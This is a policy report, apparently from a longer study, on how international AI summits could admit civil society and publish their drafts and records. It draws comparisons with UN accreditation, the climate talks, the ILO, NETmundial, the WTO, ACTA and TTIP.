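But the companies write the answers themselves, and any company can stay out. Their answers also cover what they say they do, which may differ from what they promised at a summit. The two schemes would work better together if companies had to report on each Seoul promise by name and link to their evidence.

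### Proposals for a register of commitments

Besides published answers, participants in the May 2026 workshop on the Geneva summit wanted a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines, a review between summits and some form of independent monitoring, according to the Global Network Initiative. An entry for the Seoul promise might have looked like this.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
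|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a framework for managing severe risks |
| Owner | A named executive at the company |
| Deadline | The opening day of the Paris summit |
| Review between summits | October 2024 |
| Reviewer | A research institute that takes no money from the company |
| Result | Met, partly met or missed, with a link to the evidence |

The participants discussed three models. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records, and some trackers use traffic-light colours to show progress on the recommendations. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative sets standards for publishing information about oil, gas and mining, including what companies pay to governments. The third model is the Global Network Initiative's system for checking its member companies. The Global Network Initiative helped to run the workshop, so it had an interest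 in this model. The North American group conceded that a simple tracker might be a more realistic start.

The Asian regional group suggested asking anyone who proposes a summit session to name an owner and a review process, so that any promise made there would have both. Latin American participants wanted enforceable language on human rights, digital sovereignty, the environment and supply chains. Governments would find that considerably harder to agree to than a register, since they can promise to report on their progress without accepting a new legal duty.

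| Test | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima framework | Proposed register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific promise | One clear deadline and several vague duties | A general code of conduct | Precise wording, an owner and a deadline |
| Public record | A list of signatories, with policies on separate websites | Answers to the same questions on one website | One list with results |
| Someone able to question | Nobody appointed | Any reader, with no right to a reply | An independent monitor |
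| Consequence | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, unless other rules apply |

A register would make broken commitments easier to notice, but it wouldn't penalize anyone for breaking them. The participants suggested linking summit commitments to the UN Global Dialogue, national AI strategies and human rights reporting. A government that missed its deadline might then have to explain why outside the summits.

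Tracking could also backfire, because a company that expects a public score may promise only what it already does. A register that only counts kept promises would rank that company above a competitor that attempted something difficult and finished late. The organisers could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for every pledge and having the reviewer assess how much each one would change what the company does.

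The summits have no permanent secretariat that could maintain the register. Swiss officials told the workshop that they wanted to give the series' results more continuity without duplicating other forums. A register would do that with few resources, and Switzerland could start with the promises made in Geneva in 2027 before trying to reconstruct those from earlier summits.

Civil society can keep such a list without a seat at the summit, as METR's count shows, but outsiders can't oblige a company to name an owner or answer a reviewer. Someone has to get those terms into the pledge while governments and companies are still writing it. A union or rights group at the Seoul summit might have asked for them, but any government there could have done so too.

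### Agendas and legitimacy

The AI summits give only mixed support to the claim that exclusion narrows the agenda. Bletchley fits the claim, since it had no unions and did not focus on dismissal by algorithm. But Seoul had a wider agenda despite a smaller share of civil society participants, and rights issues rarely appeared in the titles of New Delhi's high-level sessions even though far more civil society groups came. The host's priorities seem to matter more than the number of civil society groups.

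The timing of outside groups' participation may matter too. Civil society was heavily involved in the Council of Europe's preparatory committee, and Schneider said that the first draft of the treaty included insights from that work. That draft covered private companies and contained the list of bans. Early access plausibly helped bring these subjects into the negotiations, although many European governments also wanted a broad treaty.

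Legitimacy is harder to assess because the word can mean either that a process deserves acceptance, which is a moral judgement, or that people accept it, which researchers can measure. The groups that protested in July 2023 made the moral argument when they wrote that their exclusion undermined the Council of Europe's transparency and accountability. They had a good case, given the committee's own instructions on civil society.

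There is less evidence that the organisations involved stopped accepting the process. All four that applied for observer status at the January 2023 meeting, including the European Consumer Organisation, received it, although the same meeting upheld the closed group. The Council of Europe now counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry among those "actively involved" in developing the treaty. That total includes people who could comment on drafts but not watch governments write them, so it is poor evidence that the process was open. Surveys and experiments can test whether the wider public trusts an agreement less when governments negotiate it in private.

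## Rules for admitting non-governmental organisations to international meetings

The observers at the Council of Europe lost access to the drafting, but they could still attend the full meetings because the committee's terms of reference listed them by name. No AI summit has given outside groups such a status, although other international bodies have done so for decades. Most of these bodies use the term "non-governmental organisation" (NGO), which usually includes trade associations and research institutes as well as civil society.

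### Consultative status at the UN

Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 member states, to make "suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs. ECOSOC's resolution 1996/31, *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), sets out the current arrangements. An NGO that applies must have existed for at least two years and have a headquarters, a democratically adopted constitution and a way for members to control what it does. It should get most of its money from its members, or explain why it doesn't, and it must declare any government funding.

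The resolution creates three classes of NGO:

- **General status** is for large membership organisations that work on most of ECOSOC's subjects. They can propose agenda items and have statements of up to 2,000 words circulated to governments.
- **Special status** is for organisations with expertise in a few fields. Their statements can have 500 words for ECOSOC itself and 1,500 for its commissions.
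- **The Roster** is for organisations that ECOSOC expects to consult occasionally. They can attend meetings in their own field but need an invitation to submit a statement.

The power to propose agenda items is the most valuable of these rights. An organisation with general status can ask a commission to take up a subject if it gives 63 days' notice, and the item goes on the agenda if two thirds of the governments voting agree. That is a high bar, but AI summits have no procedure for making governments vote on an outsider's proposal. Under the resolution, NGOs may also take part actively in UN conferences, but this "does not entail a negotiating role".

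A committee of 19 states screens the applicants, and ECOSOC makes the final decision. A committee member that dislikes an applicant can delay the application by asking a question, without having to argue for a refusal. The application then waits for an answer, often until the next session, when another question may follow. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, from a global alliance of civil society groups, describes states asking repetitive questions about minor details and concludes that the backlog of applications isn't accidental.

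The backlog is large. At the session that ended in June 2026, the committee had 463 applications. It recommended 90 (19%), deferred 322 (70%) and closed 49 because the applicants had missed a deadline for answering questions, according to the United Nations. Two years earlier, it recommended 103 of 476 applications, and 344 of the 476 had already been deferred at least once, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024).

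These totals don't show how many of the questions were reasonable. The committee has to ask some questions to check funding and government links, and a small charity may answer slowly. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the longest delays. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years before ECOSOC voted to grant it status in 2022.

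That vote shows that the full Council can overrule its committee. It seldom does, so the committee's membership matters a great deal. In April 2026 ECOSOC elected the 19 states that will serve for four years from 2027. Democracy Without Borders reports that the research group Freedom House rates only five of them "free". Governments on the committee also complain about it. At the June meeting, Israel's representative said that bias had too often affected Jewish and Israeli organisations.

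Many UN processes outside ECOSOC admit organisations that hold ECOSOC consultative status and require other organisations to go through a separate procedure.

### One objection at the cybersecurity talks

From 2021 to 2025, a UN working group discussed how states should behave in cyberspace. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced it in 2026. Both used a non-objection procedure to admit organisations. In the working group, states could object only to organisations without consultative status, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG agrees on modalities of stakeholder participation*. The Global Mechanism's rules, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, make the same distinction.

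In 2022, 86 organisations without UN consultative status applied to join the UN working group on cybersecurity, and states blocked 32 of them (37%). CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* lists Microsoft, the London think tank Chatham House and FIRST, a global association of cyberattack response teams, among those blocked. States also blocked the Russian security company Kaspersky and Moscow's state institute for training diplomats.

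Ukraine objected to a few Russian groups, saying it thought they had ties to the Russian government. Russia objected to the rest and gave no reason (Pytlak, 2022, *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7*).

The refusals increased when the Global Mechanism opened applications in April 2026. States blocked 50 of 92 applicants (54%), and Russia alone blocked 43, according to the Dutch statement in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The EU counted only 70 applicants, perhaps because it left out those with consultative status, which would put the refusals at 71%. (The prepared text, EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), has 43 blocked organisations where the spoken version has 50, so somebody seems to have mixed up Russia's objections with the total.)

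At the July session, Russia's representative answered critics by arguing that states had agreed to this procedure and were entitled to use it. The rules also require NGOs to be objective and avoid politicising the talks, and Russia said that the groups it had rejected blamed states for cyberattacks without evidence. It then complained that other governments had blocked Russian NGOs. The Russian Federation (2022) had already accused some countries of rejecting organisations merely because of where they came from.

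A government may fairly suspect that an NGO speaks for a rival state, as Ukraine did. But an objection to 43 organisations, including universities and security companies on several continents, looks more like a policy than a series of individual judgements. Outsiders can't check this because the rules let the objecting state choose whether to give even a general reason, and any reason it gives goes only to the chair.

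The procedure for reversing an objection is weak. The chair can consult the states concerned for up to three months and then propose admitting the organisation, but only if there is consensus, which requires the agreement of the state that objected. In 2026 the chair approached all eight objecting states and none withdrew its objection. A year earlier, 42 countries had supported a proposal by Canada and Chile to let a majority decide when a single state objects, according to Digital Watch. Others refused because they wanted to keep the process between governments.

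The blocked organisations lost their place at the plenary sessions. At the session set aside for accredited organisations, 14 asked to speak and the chair gave them four minutes each. Any organisation can still submit written comments. Canada, Switzerland and several other governments also hold that objections don't apply to the informal expert groups, which first meet on 7–11 December 2026.

Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) reply in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that comments have less effect once a text has taken shape. Both work for organisations that were among the 50. They add that poorer countries lose most, because rich governments can pay for their own experts. New Zealand is not a poor country, but it made a similar point about being small and remote.

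Blocks are not always permanent. The United Nations transcript shows that FIRST and the Moscow institute, both refused in 2022, spoke at the July session. FIRST used part of its four minutes to support the blocked organisations' joint statement.

### Letting the other states decide

The UN used a different rule for its treaty on cybercrime. General Assembly resolution 75/282, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021), allowed NGOs with consultative status to simply register. For the others, the chair drew up a list and sent it to governments, which could object. The negotiating committee then made the final decision on who could take part.

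One state's objection could therefore prompt a debate but could not by itself exclude an organisation. The resolution doesn't specify what majority the committee needed to admit an organisation. Even if it was two thirds, the strictest majority the resolution mentions, an objecting state would have needed more than a third of the votes to block admission. Objecting states were also less free to withhold their reasons, because if another government asked, they had to give the general reason to that government, the chair and the secretariat.

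Russia promoted this treaty, so it has taken part in talks where it could not exclude organisations on its own. It may not have wanted that rule, though. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly changed the section on participation just before adopting the resolution.

Rights groups were admitted to the negotiations but did not get the treaty they wanted. Many that followed the talks opposed the text the Assembly adopted in December 2024, mainly because they thought its surveillance powers lacked safeguards.

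ECOSOC's 1996 resolution has a similar procedure for UN conferences that is more generous to applicants. Governments have 14 days to comment on an application, and the applicant sees the comments and can respond. The secretariat must explain any recommendation to refuse. If the preparatory committee doesn't decide within 24 hours of taking up the recommendations, the applicant gets interim accreditation. Delay therefore helps the applicant, unlike in the NGO committee, where it helps whoever is asking the questions.

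### The one-third rule in the climate talks

The UN climate convention makes it much harder for objectors to keep an organisation out. Under Article 7(6), quoted in the UNFCCC's *Admission of observers* (2025), any body "qualified in matters covered by the Convention" that asks to attend may be admitted as an observer "unless at least one third of the Parties present object". Once admitted, an organisation can normally attend later conferences without applying again.

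The number of objections needed to exclude an organisation can greatly affect its chance of admission. Suppose each government independently has a 1% chance of objecting. If one objection is enough, the chance of admission with *n* governments present is 0.99 to the power *n*.

| Governments present | Chance of admission if one objection is enough | Objections needed under the one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
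| 28 (as at Bletchley, with the UK) | 75% | 10 |
| 90 (about as many as signed in New Delhi) | 40% | 30 |
| 193 (all UN members) | 14% | 65 |

Under the one-third rule, the chance of a refusal is practically zero in all three cases. Under a single-state veto, an organisation that 99% of governments would accept usually fails to get into a meeting of all UN member states. Each additional country makes a veto more likely, so a host that invites more governments would end up with fewer NGOs.

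The 2026 figures from the cybersecurity talks are a better test because governments don't object at random. Only eight states objected to any organisation. If all eight had objected to the same one with every UN member present, they would still have been 57 states short of the third needed to block it, so all 50 blocked organisations would have been admitted.

The one-third rule has its own weaknesses. Ukraine could not have used it to keep out groups it considered arms of the Russian state. A large enough bloc could still exclude an organisation, and the main bloc of developing countries has more than twice the votes it would need. A government that loses an argument over admission may also become less willing to negotiate.

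The more serious problems in the climate talks arise after admission. Observers asked for 30,000 places at the 2021 conference in Glasgow, but only 10,000 were available, according to the UNFCCC's *Admission and Registration*. The secretariat divides places among organisations according to demand, the size of the venue and whether they have wasted places before. Because observer status is "virtually a permanent state of affairs", inactive organisations stay on the list while the number of applicants grows. The secretariat has suggested making organisations reapply every five years.

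The conferences are also closed to the general public, and people from loosely organised movements such as Fridays for Future have no organisation to register them. The secretariat advises them to find an admitted organisation or a government that will include them in its delegation. This works for people with contacts, but it means the official lists don't reliably show who represents whom.

Observer status doesn't guarantee access to the negotiating rooms. In June 2026, environmental groups told governments that freedom of expression "requires presence in the rooms" (Demand Climate Justice, *SB64 Intervention*, 2026).

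The one-third rule admits industry as easily as campaigners, since trade associations can qualify as non-profits. A body can address this by publishing grounds for refusal. To keep out the tobacco industry and groups that work for it, the WHO FCTC, the global treaty on tobacco control, denies observer status to any organisation that meets any one of its published criteria for exclusion. An AI forum would probably want AI companies to attend, but it could use published criteria to decide whether a charity that depends on an AI company's funding counts as civil society or industry.

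### Votes for employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives employers and workers much more than observer status. Under its constitution, each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government must choose the last two in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. All four vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government.

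Governments have half the votes, and the conference needs two thirds to adopt a treaty. If every delegate votes, governments that all vote together still need a third of the employers' and workers' votes. Employers and workers each have a quarter of the votes, so neither group can block a treaty alone. Governments and employers together can outvote the workers, but they have to do it in public. Observers in the other models have far less power than either group.

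The system depends on organisations that can credibly speak for large groups of people. Where a government controls the unions, the workers' delegate may in practice be another government delegate. Other delegates can challenge that person's credentials, but the conference can refuse admission only by a two-thirds vote. Many people also work outside any union. Rights groups, consumer groups and other NGOs can attend as observers but cannot vote.

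This last point would be a problem for AI. Workers and employers are the obvious parties to a dispute about dismissal by algorithm, but they can't speak for people the police have misidentified using facial recognition, and nobody has a membership list for that group.

### A duty to promote participation

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information and decisions, has mostly European members. Its meetings, like the climate talks, admit NGOs unless at least one-third of the members present object. Unusually, Article 3(7) also requires members to promote the treaty's principles in other international bodies on environmental matters.

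In 2005 the members of the Aarhus Convention adopted the Almaty Guidelines. Under these guidelines, states should support public participation at every relevant stage of international decisions on the environment. If a forum limits who can attend, it should have a reasonable basis and publish its standards, in advance if possible. Selection should be fair and quick, and organisers should make a special effort to include people who are heavily affected but lack the means to come.

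The Guidelines aren't binding and don't give any NGO a right to attend a particular meeting. A treaty member that follows them can only try to persuade other governments, many of which never joined the treaty.

Still, Switzerland is a member. If the Geneva summit discusses the electricity and water that data centres use, as the Paris summit discussed energy, campaigners could reasonably argue that Article 3(7) applies to that part of the programme. The argument would be weak for the rest. But Switzerland could adopt the part of the Guidelines on publishing a standard for exclusion for the whole summit, since nothing about that practice is specific to the environment.

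### Equal footing at internet meetings

Governments agreed to create the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005. Anyone interested in internet governance can register, and no committee of states screens applicants. Participants can speak from the floor whether they are ministers or students. An IGF paper lists governments, international organisations, companies, civil society and the technical community as the forum's participants, and members of all these groups help to choose the programme.

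Governments could accept this because the IGF makes no binding decisions, but that also lets officials and executives ignore what they hear. Some discussion at the IGF is still private. For example, the expert group that wrote the IGF paper met under the Chatham House Rule.

NETmundial, held in São Paulo on 23–24 April 2014, tried to keep participants on an equal footing while also producing an agreed text. Brazil called the meeting after revelations about American mass surveillance. Committees from governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic community prepared the meeting, and the organisers published a draft text for anyone to comment on. In the hall, each of the four groups had its own microphone, and the chairs called on the groups in turn, without giving governments priority.

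The meeting ended with a non-binding statement of principles for governing the internet. Russia, Cuba and India withheld their support. Many civil society groups were disappointed, mainly because the text was weak on surveillance and left out net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. But these groups had been able to argue about the wording before it was final, which few NGOs have managed at an AI summit.

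### Three models at a two-day AI summit

Suppose a host has 1,000 places at a two-day summit and expects 90 governments to attend. It would allocate the places differently depending on whether it followed the rules of the climate talks, the ILO or NETmundial.

| | Climate rule | ILO model | NETmundial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would get in | Non-profits with relevant expertise, including trade associations | Two officials, one employer and one worker from each country | Anyone who registers, with places shared among four groups |
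| Who could block them | 30 governments acting together | Their own government, or two thirds of the delegates | No government, but the organisers divide the places |
| What they could do | Observe, and speak if there is time | Speak and vote | Speak in turn and help draft |
| What the host would have to change | Keep a permanent list and publish a rule for sharing places | Give up control of the guest list and put the declaration to a vote | Publish a draft early and set up a mixed drafting committee |

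Under the climate rule, space would be a bigger obstacle than objections. If governments took 400 places and 1,200 organisations qualified, half of the organisations would be left out even at one place each. The host would need separate quotas for business and civil society so that trade associations didn't take most of the places. Without a permanent secretariat for the series, the host would also have to pass its list to the next host. Companies such as OpenAI would not qualify as non-profits, so the host would have to invite them separately or leave their trade associations to represent them.

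The ILO model would take up 360 places, 90 of them for workers. It would have fitted even the Bletchley summit, where four delegates from each of the 28 governments would have made 112 people, including 28 workers' representatives, and left room for almost 40 researchers and others among the 150 who came. But the United States would have had one seat for all its AI companies, which was not what Sunak wanted. Governments would also be reluctant to let anyone else vote on a declaration in their name. I can't see a host adopting this model soon, although one could try it without a vote in a single session on AI and work.

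NETmundial is the easiest model for a host to copy because it needs no permission from other governments. Brazil organised it in a little over six months, and Switzerland has about as long before June 2027. But with campaigners on the drafting committee, a government might refuse to sign a text that it would have accepted from diplomats, and a host that judges success by the number of signatures will not like that risk.

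A host can combine parts of different models. Switzerland could use the climate talks' threshold for admission and NETmundial's microphone system for deciding who speaks, while keeping a security briefing for governments closed. It would still need to vet visitors. If the police rejected someone, the host could tell that person the general reason and give them a few days to reply, as the UN has required for its own conferences since 1996.

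## Rules for publishing drafts, records and reasons

Organisations that can't get into a summit can still follow it if the host publishes enough. Publishing requires no extra seats or security checks, and a government can usually release its own papers without asking anyone. Timing matters as much as content, because outsiders can do little with a draft once governments have signed the final version.

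| Document | What an outsider can check | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Guest list | Who has access, and which groups are missing | After the host has filled the places |
| Agenda | Which subjects the host has left out | After the host has fixed the sessions and speakers |
| Drafts | Which clauses changed between versions | After governments have agreed the text |
| Governments' positions | Whether a government argued abroad for what it promised at home | After its parliament has approved the result |
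| Minutes | Which objections came up and how others answered them | After the next meeting on the same subject |
| Replies to submissions | Whether the organisers considered a proposal, and why they rejected it | After the final draft |

The Bletchley summit shows that publishing information a few weeks earlier or later can matter. The UK government published its *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) sixteen days before the summit, but released the guest list only the day before. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), published nine days before the opening, could only guess whether civil society would be at the meeting with the prime minister.

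After the summit, an MP asked for lists of those invited and those who attended. The UK government replied with a link to a list of the organisations that had attended. An invitation list would have shown whether the missing groups had declined or had not been invited. In January 2024 the government promised a more detailed list of attendees "in due course" and said it was making sure the list complied with data protection law.

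### The WTO's automatic deadlines

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a simple way to stop officials from forgetting to release documents: most restrictions expire by themselves.

The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), produced about 88,000 official documents from 1947 to 1995. About 49,000 of them (56%), each more than ten years old, were still restricted in May 2006, when the WTO (2006) decided to release them all.

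Under a decision of 14 May 2002, all official WTO documents are public except for a few categories (WTO, 2002).

| Restricted document | When it becomes public |
|---|---|
| A paper that a government submits as restricted | After its first discussion or 60 days, whichever is earlier, unless that government asks for more time |
| A restricted paper by the secretariat | After 60 days, or 90 if a government asks for more time |
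| Minutes of meetings | 45 days after circulation |
| Papers on a country's application to join | When the group handling the application adopts its report |

The secretariat normally circulates minutes within three weeks, so the public can read them about nine weeks after a meeting. By then it is usually too late to influence the decision, but a journalist can still ask a minister about the decision.

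The rule is weaker where governments bargain hardest. Papers on a new member's application can stay restricted for years, until the terms are settled. A government can also keep its own paper restricted by repeatedly requesting 30-day extensions. The rule covers only documents in the WTO's official series, so it doesn't apply to proposals that negotiators pass around informally.

An AI summit could copy the expiry dates without these gaps, but the host would need to limit the number of extensions and treat every draft of the declaration as an official document.

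### ACTA: a secret draft that leaked twice

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights, negotiated by the EU, the United States and nine other countries. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament Resolution on the transparency* (2010), the participants had agreed to publish negotiating documents only if all of them consented. Any single participant could therefore keep a draft secret, just as any single state can exclude an organisation from the UN's cybersecurity talks.

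On 10 March 2010, the European Parliament voted 633 to 13 to demand access to the texts. Its *Resolution on the transparency and state of play* (2010) also criticised the participants for avoiding established bodies such as the WTO, which already had rules on informing the public.

Less than two weeks later, the whole consolidated draft leaked. Together with an earlier leak, it made the complete current text public, according to the Canadian law professor Geist (2010) in *The Consolidated Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement Leaks*. On 16 April the participants agreed to release a draft, and they published it five days later, according to USTR's *The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative Releases Draft Text of ACTA* (2010). The Commission attributed the release to its own request to the other participants, which it had made because of Parliament's vote. The leak probably helped too, since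 it left little to keep secret.

The negotiators did not make publication routine. They kept the next draft secret, reportedly because one delegation objected that little had changed, but it leaked on 14 July. Intellectual Property Watch's *Alleged New ACTA Draft Text Leaked* (2010) reports that this version appeared to show which delegations were behind the changes. The negotiators might have kept the most sensitive information private by publishing a draft without those names.

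The EU and 22 of its member states signed ACTA in January 2012, but the treaty still needed the European Parliament's consent. After street protests and a petition with 2.8 million signatures, Parliament rejected it in July by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. This was the first time Parliament had used its new power to reject a trade agreement, according to the European Parliament (2012).

It is unclear whether secrecy caused the treaty's rejection. An official draft had been public for more than two years by the time of the vote, and David Martin, the member who recommended rejection, argued that the treaty was too vague and could endanger citizens' liberties. Secrecy may have made people less willing to trust vague wording, but the vote can't show how many members would have supported the same text after open talks.

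### What the EU published in its talks with the United States

In 2014 the European Commission was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). That year the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the secrecy of the talks. Her office received more than 6,000 emails on the subject.

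That November, the Commission promised to publish the negotiating texts that it shared with EU governments and the European Parliament, including its formal proposals for the trade rules. It withheld its offers on tariffs, services, investment and public contracts, which it considered the core of the confidential part of the talks. It also said it would not publish American papers or joint texts without American consent.

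This division makes sense if negotiators tend to posture when watched. A government is ready to defend its opening proposal in public, but it may want to trade its offers on tariffs. The joint texts are a harder case. They were among the papers outsiders most wanted, because they showed both sides' positions next to each other.

O'Reilly accepted in her decision of January 2015 that some papers had to stay confidential, at least at sensitive moments. But she rejected the idea that the United States could veto publication. EU law lets institutions withhold a document to protect international relations, and she set out what that requires:

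- The institution has to show that the content of that particular document would cause harm. A document about foreign relations isn't automatically exempt.
- If another government asks for secrecy, it has to give a reason based on a legitimate interest.
- The other government's displeasure is not enough.

She also made ten suggestions. The most useful for a summit is that officials should consider publishing a document as soon as they finish it and again at fixed intervals. If they withhold it, they should still publish its reference number, its title if possible, and their reason for withholding it. Outsiders would then know the document existed and could challenge the reason.

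O'Reilly argued that this needn't create more work, because officials would just assess documents earlier instead of waiting for requests. The Commission had already assessed 807 TTIP documents in response to requests and released all or part of 520 of them (64%).

O'Reilly also made suggestions about lobbying. The Commission had agreed to disclose meetings that commissioners, their advisers and directors-general held with outside organisations. She wanted it to do the same for lower-ranking officials, including the negotiators, and to name everyone present. She also wanted it to publish all submissions unless the sender gave a good reason for confidentiality and supplied a public summary.

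The Commission later said that its list of TTIP documents would be comprehensive and that it was still trying to persuade the United States to be more open, as Social Platform's *Ombudsman commends Commission for progress on transparency in TTIP negotiations* reports. The talks stalled in 2016, so Parliament never voted on an agreement and there is no result to compare with ACTA's.

The ACTA and TTIP negotiations suggest that governments should agree on publication rules before they start drafting. ACTA's participants had promised not to publish texts unless all of them agreed. O'Reilly found no such promise in the TTIP talks, so the EU was free to publish its own texts.

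### Showing what happened to people's comments

A published draft is more useful when its authors also explain what they did with the comments on it. After finishing a report, the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, publishes the earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. A major report can receive tens of thousands of comments. Readers can look up an objection and judge whether the authors had a good reason to reject it.

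The replies come out too late for reviewers to contest them in the same report. But authors may take comments more seriously if they know other scientists will read their replies. The UN Scientific Panel could also publish replies to reviewers' comments on its 2027 report.

For policy meetings, the closest equivalent is the *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, which participants adopted in April 2024 at a follow-up to the 2014 NETmundial meeting. The guidelines list twelve steps for an open process. In step 7, organisers prepare a draft and consult everyone interested. In step 8, they revise it while "transparently reporting on how inputs were considered, and the corresponding reasons".

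Publishing reasons matters because a union can't learn from a count of submissions or a summary of themes why its proposal on dismissing workers by algorithm is missing from the text.

The full statement from the meeting (NETmundial+10, 2024) extends these ideas to processes in which only governments decide. Its non-binding guidelines call on the organisers of these processes to publish a timeline that marks the main chances to participate, and to record dissenting views and how they evaluated contributions. At a 2025 workshop covered by Digital Watch, Valeria Betancourt was still calling for feedback that showed how organisers had used people's contributions.

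The São Paulo organisers followed much of their own advice. They held an online consultation from 1 to 15 April 2024 and published all 154 contributions. According to InternetNZ's *Strengthening Multistakeholder Internet Governance at NETmundial+10*, they shared a draft before the meeting, where participants queued at a separate microphone for each stakeholder group to suggest changes. The final report (NETmundial+10, 2024) sorts the contributions into 2,766 items, and a separate document contains the participants' names and the full transcripts.

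Anyone can therefore compare the preliminary and final NETmundial+10 texts. The preliminary text called for a digital world that respects "fundamental rights", while the final one has "human rights and fundamental freedoms". Readers can search the contributions and transcripts for the source of the change, although a direct explanation from the drafters would be quicker.

The process took a month from consultation to final text, so a summit host could hardly argue that it had no time for something similar. But two weeks is a short time for a network of small organisations to agree on a response, and a host with half a year should allow more.

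Replying to every submission separately may be unrealistic. At fifteen minutes each, the 1,532 submissions to the first UN Global Dialogue would have taken one person about ten working weeks. Grouping similar proposals and publishing one reply to each group would be much faster.

### Freedom-of-information requests

When organisers publish nothing, outsiders can ask a government for its records under national law. Many governments hold copies of the same meeting papers, so a draft sent to 90 governments may be available from one of them even if the host refuses to release it. These laws don't bind the UN itself, though, and most contain an exemption for international relations.

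In the UK, that exemption is in section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act. Officials must first show that releasing the information would, or would be likely to, harm relations with another state or British interests abroad. They then weigh the public interest in releasing it against the public interest in keeping it secret. The EU's exception has no second step, so proof of harm is enough. If UK officials refuse, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

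Records of leaders' conversations are hard to obtain in this way. In March, the ICO (2026) upheld a refusal to release records of a communication between Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer about an incident at Trump's Scottish golf course. In April, the ICO (2026) upheld another refusal, for records of a January 2025 meeting with the Malaysian prime minister. The decision came fifteen months after the meeting. A campaigner who waited that long after a summit might get an answer only after the next summit was over.

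A request can still establish which records exist. In a case about two of the prime minister's calls, the Cabinet Office at first refused to confirm that it held any records. During the ICO's investigation, it admitted holding a very small amount. The ICO (2026) found that this included a readout of a call with Trump, but that the Cabinet Office held no briefing papers for either call.

American officials used similar arguments about ACTA. According to KEI, a US group that works on intellectual property, they cited national security when they refused a request for seven negotiating papers. The papers included EU proposals on border measures and civil enforcement. In a court declaration about another group's request, an official at USTR, the US trade negotiators' office, argued that the records contained information from foreign governments and that releasing them would damage national security.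 Levine complained in *Transparency Soup* (2010) that officials were using the freedom-of-information law to prevent disclosure.

Requests about AI summits have had more success, mostly because they sought information about money and access. The most successful was about a closed conference in San Francisco in November 2024 for companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. The requester asked the UK's technology department, DSIT, who the guests were and how it had chosen them. DSIT replied a week later, describing the target audience but withholding individuals' names as personal data (*Response*, 2024).

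The requester then made a second request, asking for organisations instead. DSIT's *Response* (2024) gave the selection criteria, the limit of 90 places and a list of 44 organisations, whose researchers it oddly calls "signatories" to the commitments. The list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and Mozilla, but no trade union or consumer organisation. The answer arrived on 7 October, six weeks before the conference, so groups missing from the list still had time to ask for a place.

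The Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* contains most of the correspondence a requester had asked for about the Bletchley summit. Officials removed personal details, internal advice and frank exchanges of views, but did not rely on an exemption for international relations. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a question about cost, issued eleven months after the summit, gives the department's spending as £27.7 million.

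A request in India revealed that the organisers of the exhibition beside the New Delhi summit had earned about 670 million rupees by selling space (Business Today, 2026). The government had told parliament that it spent 650 million rupees on the summit up to 9 March (The Tribune, 2026). Exhibitors therefore seem to have paid about as much as the government reported spending, though the two figures may not cover the same items. It would be useful to ask which companies paid most.

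No government had to reveal another's negotiating position to give these answers. A request for successive drafts of a summit declaration, with each government's comments, would be a much tougher test of the law.

### Withholding names or delaying release

A host that doesn't want to publish everything immediately can publish a record that leaves out who said what, or release the full record later.

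The Chatham House Rule is the best-known way of leaving out names. It lets a minister admit to a problem without being named in the press, but voters can't find out whether it was their own minister. The Rule also doesn't require anyone to write a report, so outsiders may learn nothing unless the organisers publish a summary, as they did for the Zurich roundtable on the Geneva summit.

Leaving names out of a summary protects participants less well when the group is small. If only one government is known to oppose a duty to report AI incidents, a summary that mentions such an objection more or less identifies that government.

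Timed release eventually makes the names public. The delay should depend on the reason for secrecy, so it could be short for a routine discussion and much longer for an offer that a government may want to make again. Summits happen every year or so, and a government that revealed its fallback position after a few months could have less bargaining power at the next one.

A host could combine the two methods by publishing an unattributed summary within weeks and the attributed record after five years, as the US Federal Reserve does with its transcripts. It should set the release date before the meeting, when nobody knows whom the record might embarrass.

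### A publication schedule for a summit

The following schedule combines these rules for a two-day summit. Its dates are for the Geneva summit, which opens on 21 June 2027, but another host could use the same intervals. Switzerland has not adopted this schedule.

| When | Date for Geneva | What to publish | What the host may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before | 21 December 2026 | Timetable for decisions and comments; invitation criteria; rules on confidentiality; a monthly list of meetings with outside organisations | Trade secrets discussed at those meetings |
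| Four months before | 21 February | Draft agenda; submissions received so far | Confidential parts of a submission, if the sender supplies a public summary |
| Three months before | 21 March | First draft of the declaration, open for comments for four weeks | Governments' offers and fallback positions |
| Two months before | 21 April | Provisional list of invited organisations, updated weekly | Names of people at personal risk |
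| Six weeks before | 10 May | Second draft, with replies to comments and reasons | Which government asked for each change |
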